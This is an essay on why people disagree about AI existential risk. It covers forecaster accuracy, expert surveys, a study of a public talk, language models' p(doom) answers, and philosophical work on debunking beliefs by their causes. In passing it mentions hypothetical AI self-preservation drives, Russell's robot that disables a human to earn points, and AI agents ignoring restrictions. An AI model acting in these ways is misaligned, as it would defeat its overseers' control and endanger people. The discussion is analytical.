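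Some guests also offered psychological explanations. Six pessimists said either that people are complacent because no catastrophe has happened yet, or that researchers avoid an unsettling thought. Two optimists attributed fear of AI to a century of stories about robots, another compared predictions of doom to a new religion, and another attributed the fear to status anxiety among men used to being the smartest person around. Turing had used nearly the same motive to explain why clever people deny that machines can think.

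These diagnoses make up only about 10 of the roughly 200 chains of reasoning on existential risk, and the two sides used them about equally often. The guests mostly argued about AI itself. But they were speaking in public to an interviewer with a technical background, and they may offer such diagnoses more often among friends.

### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

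| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anyone who deferred to the superforecasters about AI because of their record would have been more surprised by these results than someone who deferred to the experts.

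But across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may have expected too much of technology in general and been lucky that AI was the exception.

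Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change, which casts some doubt on the sceptics' starting point. A person can build an excellent record by predicting slow change, because that prediction is usually right, but the record is then weak evidence of how well they would recognize an exception.

The institute had hoped that accuracy in the short run would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about the risks to humanity by 2100. The accuracy scores cover hydrogen and carbon capture as well as AI, so they are a crude measure for this purpose. Someone can also foresee that AI will win a mathematics medal without knowing whether it will be dangerous.

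Forecasters can do better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a later survey in which the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. In the clearest miss, forecasters again guessed too low, by 20 points on a cybersecurity test.

The tournament's next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Both figures look low now that the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

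### Unfamiliar or in denial?

Ignorance of the arguments can't explain why people still disagree after arguing about AI for 80 hours, but most AI researchers have never had such a long debate. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that some are calm because they don't know the arguments, rather than because they find them too upsetting to think about.

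Field found two clusters of opinion. Experts who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They also wanted powerful AI sooner. In the other cluster, experts who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

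These are clusters of opinions, though, and the experts didn't divide neatly into two camps. Of those surveyed, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

The experts who knew least about AI safety worried least. Only 21% of all the experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

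Some of this difference comes from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and are nearly all worried. About 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and four of them (15%) agreed. If all of the roughly ten safety researchers were in this group and none agreed, the share among the remaining 16 would be about a quarter. That is still lower than 41%, but with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance.

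People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the experts expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most knew no more than the name of the best-known argument for expecting this. A sceptic can equally use a lack of knowledge to explain worry, because the most worried participants were slightly less familiar with technical concepts in machine learning. Perhaps they would worry less if they knew more about how the systems work.

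If experts are calm because nobody has explained the danger to them, an explanation should worry them. Field's survey included a relevant experiment, in which each participant was randomly assigned one of four short readings. Three were Stuart Russell's summary of the problem of giving AI the right goals, Bill Joy's well-known essay about dangerous technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

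Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The readings about catastrophe did not clearly have more effect than the *Wired* article. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. Field concludes that experts have worldviews that are hard to change and may be defensive about them.

The result is only weak evidence against Field's suggestion that scepticism comes largely from unfamiliarity. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The readings also took less than five minutes and weren't tailored to each person's doubts. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a lasting drop in people's belief in conspiracy theories after a chatbot answered their specific reasons for believing them. Psychologists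 had often attributed such beliefs to motivated reasoning and assumed that evidence couldn't change them. An expert who ignores a general warning about AI might similarly respond to someone who addresses their actual objection.

Some participants did have objections. One criticized forecasts that just extend a trend, since by that logic transistors would eventually become smaller than the shortest physically meaningful length. That is an argument about AI progress, and a reader who makes it isn't obviously avoiding the subject.

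### An evening at Harvard

An audience at Harvard changed its views much more than Field's experts did. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk there arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%.

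That makes the change sound larger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, such as "40–60%", and the medians are the midpoints of those ranges. The median jumped 20 points because the middle answer moved up by one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. People also had to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised all the estimates.

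The less people had heard about the subject, the more their views changed, as the table shows. The table excludes one person who had heard nothing about it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
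| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if people respond to reasons, because an argument can inform only someone who hasn't already heard it. Temperament alone can't explain the pattern. But the newcomers' estimates before the talk were not clearly different from those of the better-informed people. If the newcomers were just catching up, they should have stayed close to the others, but they ended up more worried. Perhaps they had heard the best case for doom without the experts' replies. Or the experts in the room may have underrated a strong argument because they had grown used to it.

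Kestin and Soares point out that people also became more confident in their estimates, and take this as a sign that the beliefs really changed. But skilled persuasion can make people more confident whether or not what they are told is true.

People who attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably readier than most to believe it. Before this talk, 93% of those surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Of about 180 people there, only 89 answered both surveys, and 40 answered only the first. If some of those 40 left because the talk annoyed them, the results exaggerate its effect.

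The study also had no control group. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously. Soares was one of the two people who carried out the study, and he wrote the book with Yudkowsky. A fairer test would include a sceptic on the same evening, with a coin toss to decide who speaks first in each of two rooms and a survey of both audiences between the talks. If each audience moved towards the speaker it had just heard, the Harvard result would be better evidence about persuasion than about AI. A survey a month later would show how much of the change lasted.

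### Who chooses to study AI risk

The same kind of selection affects who becomes an expert on AI risk. People who find the first argument they hear convincing tend to read a second, and a few end up working on the problem, while people who find it silly move on to other subjects.

Suppose 1,000 students hear the case for AI extinction and 200 find it convincing. If one in ten of those 200 goes into AI safety, but only one in 200 of the other 800 does, the field gains 20 people who accept the argument and four who don't. A survey of the field would then find that 83% of its experts accept the argument, although 80% of the students who heard it were unconvinced. The survey result would be the same whether the 200 were unusually perceptive or unusually gullible.

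Agreement among safety researchers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among heart surgeons, whose choice of specialty didn't depend on a disputed view. The problem is severe for the worried group in the 2023 project, because people who were themselves likely to be worried had recommended its members.

One commenter on the project argued that this group also had more reason to be biased, because its members, if right, are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a risk estimate from 0.1% to 2 or 3%. The commenter would have drawn a different conclusion if the arguments had moved the superforecasters even that much.

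Selection affects the sceptics too. Superforecasters earn the title on questions that are resolved within a few years, where predicting little change is usually correct. And AI researchers as a group may be less worried than they should be if people who fear the technology avoid building it.

Hinton and Bengio are useful exceptions, since they entered the field decades before they became worried, so they can't have chosen it because of the danger. But journalists also affect which cases we hear about, because they give far more attention to a famous researcher who changes sides than to one who reads the same arguments and remains unworried.

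Researchers could avoid much of this problem by studying people who didn't choose the subject. A university with a required computer science course could randomly assign half the students to learn the arguments for and against AI extinction risk in the autumn and the other half to learn them in the spring. Comparing the two halves at the end of the autumn would show how the arguments affect people who would never have gone to hear Soares.

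### Asking language models

Language models also have no careers to protect and didn't choose to study AI risk. In his November 2026 study, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, five times each. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers' answers had varied five times as much. When asked for the most likely cause, the models named loss of control over AI in 88% of answers.

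This result does not amount to 241 impartial judgments. Models learn from text written by people, including polls of experts, essays about p(doom) and articles quoting 10%. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the other explanations may have drawn on such sources without mentioning them. Developers then train the models further to give answers that people will find acceptable, and a moderate number is a safe reply to an alarming question. The question is also about those developers' own products.

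The agreement among the models adds little evidence for the same reason. If 241 people had all read the same newspaper, their opinions wouldn't be 241 separate pieces of evidence. Kauk found that newer models agree with one another even more closely, perhaps only because they share more training data. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among humans. This apparent consensus could reinforce itself if people adopt the figure from a chatbot and repeat it in surveys that are then used to train the next model.

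Two of Kauk's results bear on whether the models are just copying what people have written. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. More capable models might assess the danger better, or they might have absorbed more of what worried people write. Models that reasoned for longer gave almost the same estimate but allowed for a worse case. If the models had worked out the 10% themselves, longer reasoning would probably have changed it, so it looks more like a remembered answer.

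Kauk suggests testing whether models still give these estimates when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If the models' answers then ranged from near zero to near certainty, as the researchers' did, the 10% would have come from the polls. If the answers still clustered around 10%, something else in the training would have to explain the clustering, and the arguments people have written about AI would be one of several possible explanations.

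## When the cause of a belief counts against it

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis complained that people no longer refuted an opponent, but assumed he was wrong and explained how he had become so silly. Lewis called this Bulverism, after an imaginary man named Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy concludes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument."

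Bulver's father was right about the triangle. His wife may also have been right that he believed it because he was a man, if schools at the time taught more geometry to boys.

### Do the sum first

Lewis imagined someone who does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank. A friend who wonders whether this is wishful thinking has to check the figures, because studying the man's state of mind won't settle the question. His wishes matter only if the figures are wrong, in which case they may help explain the mistake.

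A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's distinction between ordinary causes of a belief and the special kind of cause we call a reason. Bulverists try to show that their opponents have only causes, while they have reasons. Lewis saw that both sides can do this, and thought reason itself would be discredited as a result.

Yudkowsky gave similar advice in 2008, in a "final caution" in his chapter on biases. He warned that any true idea a person dislikes will seem to fit at least one psychological error. Researchers have named about 200 biases. If each had an independent 2% chance of seeming to fit a given idea, at least one would seem to fit 98% of the time.

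He therefore told readers to show their opponents' factual mistakes first, and asked why the psychology would matter if there were no mistakes. People learn how often asteroids hit the Earth by studying astronomy, not by judging whether a novel about an asteroid strike is gloomy and naive. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about the writer Joel Garreau, who seemed to find a story about a mind that improves slowly more mature than one about a mind that improves very fast, even though good taste can't answer the technical question of how fast a mind would improve.

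Yudkowsky thought research on biases was harder to misuse than psychoanalysis. Someone who accuses a pessimist of the conjunction fallacy has to list the details that make the pessimist's story unlikely, and the two can then argue about those details, whereas accusing the pessimist of fearing death gives them nothing about AI to discuss. But he warned that people are tempted to use research on overconfidence to discount their opponents' certainty and not their own. They then respond to evidence more slowly than if they had never heard of overconfidence.

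### People who can't do the sum

Lewis's advice works for a bank balance because most people can add. A client who can't read accounts has to trust an accountant, so it matters a great deal whether the accountant is stealing.

With AI, most people are in the client's position. A voter who hears Hubinger put the risk above 10% can't check the figure, and even other specialists haven't seen everything he has seen inside Anthropic. When the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a nuclear chain reaction could be used in a bomb, Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi was wrong, but a listener who knew no physics could only have decided which man's judgment to trust, and might well have chosen Fermi's.

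The philosopher Victor Reppert, who defends Lewis in Dangerous Idea's *Lewis's famous essay on Bulverism* (2008), objects to starting with the psychology but allows it in reply to arguments that rely on other people's beliefs. If a Christian argues that so many clever people can't all be deluded, an atheist may fairly explain how clever people come to be deluded. By the same standard, if someone argues that AI must be dangerous because Hinton and Bengio are worried, or that it must be safe because most engineers are calm, it is fair to ask what made them worried or calm.

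One of Reppert's readers went further and argued that if psychologists can explain belief in God, God is less likely to exist. Another replied that every belief, true or false, is a psychological event and so has a psychological explanation. The second reader was right that the mere existence of an explanation proves nothing. Psychologists can explain why people believe in spiders, but their explanation has to include spiders. An explanation of why people believe in ghosts might not involve ghosts at all, and that would be a better reason to doubt the belief.

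### You just believe that because…

A debunking argument holds that a belief is unjustified because its cause doesn't track the truth. White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with a cause that does track it. He believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. His memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it, since Owen is usually a boy's name.

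Other causes are more troubling. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961 because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by definition, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he accepted the distinction, in some sense, because he had gone to Oxford, and having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

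Vavova calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it affected the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Nearly every belief has such influences. People get their politics partly from their parents, and an AI researcher may have started worrying about AI risk because of a colleague at the next desk. If every irrelevant influence made a belief irrational, almost no belief would be rational.

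The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin avoided this problem by denying that such influences matter. If you have good reasons for your belief, he thought, you can count yourself lucky that your upbringing led you to it. Vavova replies with a story about a woman who watches a video in an experiment and then reads data suggesting that pets relieve the suffering of sick old people, a subject she knows nothing about. The data convince her, and she buys a puppy for her grandmother, who hates animals. The experimenters later tell her that half the videos contained hidden messages, and that everyone who watched one of those found the data compelling. They can't tell her which kind she saw.

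She can't sensibly reply that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she was therefore lucky enough to see the ordinary video. She would be using the belief in question to show that nothing had gone wrong with it. She should become less confident, but she has no reason to conclude that pets are useless to the sick, because she knew nothing about pet therapy before she read the data.

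The experimenter might also have seen hidden messages, but has no particular reason to think so. Vavova illustrates the difference with two conversations. In one, a friend remarks that you might both be brains in vats. In the other, the friend confesses to tossing a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat. Only the second conversation gives you evidence that something is wrong.

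Many diagnoses in the debate about AI are like the first friend's remark. Anyone who worries about AI might just be frightened, and anyone who doesn't might just be in denial, so pointing this out shouldn't change anyone's mind without evidence that fear or denial has affected the particular person's judgment.

Vavova answers the objection by arguing that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. To judge this independently, they must set aside the belief itself and the arguments for it. White had considered a stricter rule, under which people must lose confidence unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable. He was suspicious of it because nobody can show that all their reasoning is reliable without relying on some of it, so the rule leads to doubt about almost everything. Vavova agrees that the stricter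 rule goes too far, and her own doesn't require people to revise most of their beliefs.

White also thought that cases like Cohen's are really cases of disagreement, and that Cohen should be troubled because equally able people at Harvard think otherwise. Vavova replies that a dictator could brainwash a whole country, and the lack of dissenters wouldn't make anyone's beliefs more reliable. This matters for AI because some of the proposed biases would affect everybody. No one has experienced human extinction, so if that makes people too calm about the risk, it may make everyone too calm.

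Under Vavova's rule, Cohen did have reason to worry. He thought the two universities equally good, yet they produced opposite opinions, so something at one or both of them was misleading students. He could have stopped worrying if he had known that W. V. Quine, Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction, was a spellbinding teacher and that A. J. Ayer at Oxford was a dull one, because Harvard students would then have been more likely than Oxford students to believe whatever their teacher told them.

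People often choose jobs in AI because of what they already think about it, whereas Cohen chose his university on a whim. So telling a worried AI researcher that she would be calm if she worked at Meta doesn't challenge her belief in the same way. A closer parallel to Cohen is a student who happened to have a professor who feared AI, while her equally able cousin at another university had one who laughed at such fears. If the student has no independent reason to trust her own professor more, she and her cousin should both lose some confidence.

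Often it isn't clear whether an influence did any harm. Yarandi calls these gray cases in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*. The person has a reason to try to settle the worry but doesn't have to give up the belief in the meantime. The student, for example, could read the best work by people her professor disagrees with.

### How much a belief is worth as evidence

A listener who can't check a claim needs to know how much weight to give to someone else's belief in it. Let C be the claim that superhuman AI would escape human control, and let B be the fact that a certain engineer believes this. B is evidence for C to the degree that P(B given C) exceeds P(B given not-C). In other words, her belief counts in favour of the claim if she would be more likely to hold it if it were true than if it were false. The rule is

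odds of C after learning B = odds of C before × P(B given C) ÷ P(B given not-C).

The last two terms form the likelihood ratio. Suppose the listener initially gives C a 5% chance, which is odds of 1 to 19. The engineer would have an 80% chance of believing C if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 19 and the listener's estimate rises to about 17%.

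The listener then learns that the engineer panics easily, and decides there is a three in four chance that she would have believed C whatever the facts, and a one in four chance that she would have judged it as before. On these numbers, she would believe C 95% of the time if it were true (75% plus a quarter of 80%) and 80% of the time if it were false (75% plus a quarter of 20%). The ratio falls to about 1.2, and the listener's estimate falls to about 6%.

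If she were certain to believe C whether or not it was true, the ratio would be 1 and the listener's estimate would go back to 5%. Debunking her belief in this way doesn't lower the estimate any further. Her belief would count against C only if she were more likely to hold it when C was false than when C was true, like a car dealer who praises the brakes only when they are bad.

Now suppose the engineer is calm, and that she would be calm 80% of the time if C were false and 20% of the time if it were true. Her calm lowers the listener's estimate from 5% to 1.3%. If the listener then learns that she owns shares in an AI company, and that there is a 75% chance this would make her calm whether or not C is true, the estimate rises again to 4.2%. Exposing a sceptic's motives can therefore make an audience more worried, but only by taking away a reason for calm.

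A listener whose starting estimate of 5% came from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and who then decided that researchers' opinions were worthless, would have to go back further, to whatever seemed likely before reading the survey. People's starting points differ enormously. Someone who began at 0.1% and someone who began at 25% would both move back towards those figures after debunking the same engineer, and would disagree about as much as they did before they heard of her.

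More believers usually mean more evidence, but they can mean less if they may all share a bias. If ten engineers each had a ratio of 4 and had judged the claim independently, the odds would be more than 50,000 to 1 in favour of C. But suppose there is a three in four chance that one bias has made them all believe it, perhaps because they all trust the same teacher. Two such engineers would be barely stronger evidence than one, and all ten together would raise the estimate only from 5% to 5.2%, less than a single engineer would. Unanimous agreement makes the shared bias more likely, because ten independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would all be right only 11% of the time.

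The percentages in these examples are invented, but in some fields researchers can measure how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. Yudkowsky describes a study in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. They were right more often when they were more confident, but far less often than their stated odds implied. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, which is less than 3 to 1. When they gave odds of a million to 1 or more, they were right 90% of the time, which is 9 to 1.

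Nobody can score p(doom) estimates this way, so a listener has to guess how much an expert's worry or calm depends on the facts. People on opposite sides will guess differently.

### When the argument is open to inspection

If a drunk stranger says that 391 is 17 times 23, a sober listener can check by multiplying. Once she has, his opinion is no further evidence about the number, and his drunkenness no longer matters. In general, when a listener can fully assess an argument, the psychology of the person who made it is no further evidence for or against the conclusion.

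Most arguments about AI have parts that readers can't easily check for themselves. Anyone can check that Russell's coffee robot earns more points by disabling the human, and the motives of the person making the argument have no bearing on that arithmetic. It is much harder to check how closely real AI systems resemble the robot. A reader may have to rely on people who have studied those systems, and then their motives matter. Ng suspects some alarmists of self-interest but still prefers to argue about what a policy would do, which is clearly the better method for the parts of an argument that anyone can examine.

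Motives can also affect what an argument leaves out. A defence lawyer may say nothing false and still mislead the jury. A company may list the safety tests it ran without mentioning the ones it skipped, and a campaigner may list alarming incidents without mentioning how often AI agents stopped when they should have. Knowing the motive gives a listener a reason to check for omissions, but it does not prove that there are any.

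### The explanations side by side

The table compares the main psychological explanations of beliefs about AI risk. "Either" means the same mechanism can make people too worried or too calm. The last column shows whether the mechanism would produce the belief regardless of its truth. If so, a belief with no other source is not evidence about AI risk.

| Explanation | Direction | Mechanism | Evidence that it affects beliefs about AI | Regardless of truth? |
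|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Either | Things that come easily to mind seem likely | No direct test; fits the alarm of September 2026 only in part | Often, though real incidents also come to mind |
| Scope neglect | Mostly calm | Far larger losses feel hardly any worse | Experiments on extinction in general, with mixed results | Yes, but it concerns how much people care |
| Affect heuristic | Either | One overall feeling shapes views of both risk and benefit | Effect replicated for nuclear power and food preservatives, not for AI | Largely |
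| Detailed stories | Either | Extra details make a story feel more likely | None | Yes |
| Copying other people | Either | People treat others' calm or alarm as information | Forecasters said that a change of mind among their peers would affect them | Yes, unless the people they copy had evidence |
| Dread of the unfamiliar | Mostly alarm | New and uncontrollable hazards frighten people | Mixed: AI seems to fit the pattern, but frequent users worry more | Partly, since lack of control can be a real danger |
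| Films | Either | People treat fiction as a precedent | Weak and mixed effects on support for AI; no study measured p(doom) | Yes |
| Projected rivalry | Alarm | People imagine that machines share human ambitions | None | Yes |
| End-of-the-world belief | Alarm | AI takes the place of God in an old story | Mostly against: nonreligious Americans think the end is less near | Yes |
| Hope of living to see AI | Early dates | Forecasters expect AI just before they die | Researchers tested this and found no such pattern | Yes |
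| Anxiety or trauma | Alarm | People blame AI for distress that has another source | Weak correlations for anxiety; only personal accounts for trauma | Yes, if the distress came first |
| Self-interest | Either | People believe what pays or flatters them | Bengio's memories; survey differences too small to interpret | Partly, since people still need reasons |
| Not knowing the arguments | Calm | People overlook a danger nobody has explained to them | Less informed experts worry less, but short readings hardly changed their views | Yes |

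The explanations that would most undermine a belief tend to have the least evidence. If people feared AI only because they project human rivalry onto machines, their fear would not be evidence about AI, but nobody has shown that they do this. Self-interest is a more plausible explanation, but it undermines a belief less, because a person with a motive may also have good reasons.

Lack of knowledge is an exception, since there is some evidence that it explains why people are calm about AI risk, and calm with that cause would be almost no evidence that the risk is low. But this explanation applies only to people who don't know the arguments.

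Six of the explanations can apply to either worry or calm about AI risk, and applying one to only one side can change an estimate of the risk a great deal. Suppose a listener starts with an estimate of 5% and hears from one worried engineer and one calm engineer, who are equally reliable. Their opinions cancel out, so the estimate stays at 5%. If the listener decides that self-interest has probably biased the worried engineer, by the same amount as in the earlier examples, the estimate falls to 1.5%. If the listener suspects only the calm engineer, it rises to 15%. If the listener suspects both equally, it stays at 5%. The estimates of 1.5% and 15% differ by a factor of ten, although the listener has learned nothing about AI.

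Some of the one-sided explanations have counterparts missing from the table. A person can project human scruples onto a machine as easily as human ambition, and expect an AI agent to stop at a restriction because a decent employee would. Religious faith can make people calm about the future as well as fearful of it. These counterparts are as speculative as the originals, but anyone who accepts such speculation about their opponents should be willing to consider it about their own side.

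### Attention, probability and tone

People often say "belief in AI risk" when they mean that someone pays a lot of attention to the danger, gives it a high probability, or sounds frightened when talking about it. Explaining one of these doesn't explain the others. In the formula, B has to be a particular fact about a person, because "she can't stop reading about AI" has a different likelihood ratio from "she puts the risk at 10%".

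Salience mainly explains attention. It may help explain why Coxon's post passed 100 million views, but not why Hubinger put the risk above 10%, since he is a research leader at Anthropic and was already paying attention to AI. The bystander experiments are about action, and a person who waits for others to act may still judge the danger accurately. We also can't infer a low probability from a lack of attention. In The Argument's poll, most of the voters who expected extinction didn't treat AI as a priority.

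The affect heuristic, availability, detailed stories and self-interest can each distort someone's p(doom) in either direction. Availability also affects how much attention they pay to the risk. These four explanations matter most to a listener deciding whether to trust the estimate.

Yudkowsky noticed that people who would be horrified to hear their own child had cancer can calmly discuss the end of humanity. Some who would never hurt a child say that perhaps the human species doesn't deserve to survive. He thought that very large disasters trigger a separate way of thinking, in which "extinction" is a word from novels and philosophy books, and people forget that it includes the deaths of everyone they love. This is an observation without experimental support, but if he is right, a calm voice is poor evidence that the speaker thinks the risk is low.

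A frightened voice can also mislead. A nervous flyer may grip the armrest for the whole flight and still give the correct odds of a crash. If a psychologist traced the grip to a childhood fall, that would not be evidence against the flyer's estimate.

The same goes for an engineer who puts the risk from AI at 10% in a shaking voice. Her history may explain the shaking, but a listener would still need to know whether fear also raised her estimate. The listener could ask calm colleagues who have seen the same test results. If they say 10% too, her fear probably didn't produce the figure, though they could all share some other bias. If they say 1%, either her fear has raised her estimate or their calm has lowered theirs, and someone would have to examine the test results to find out which.
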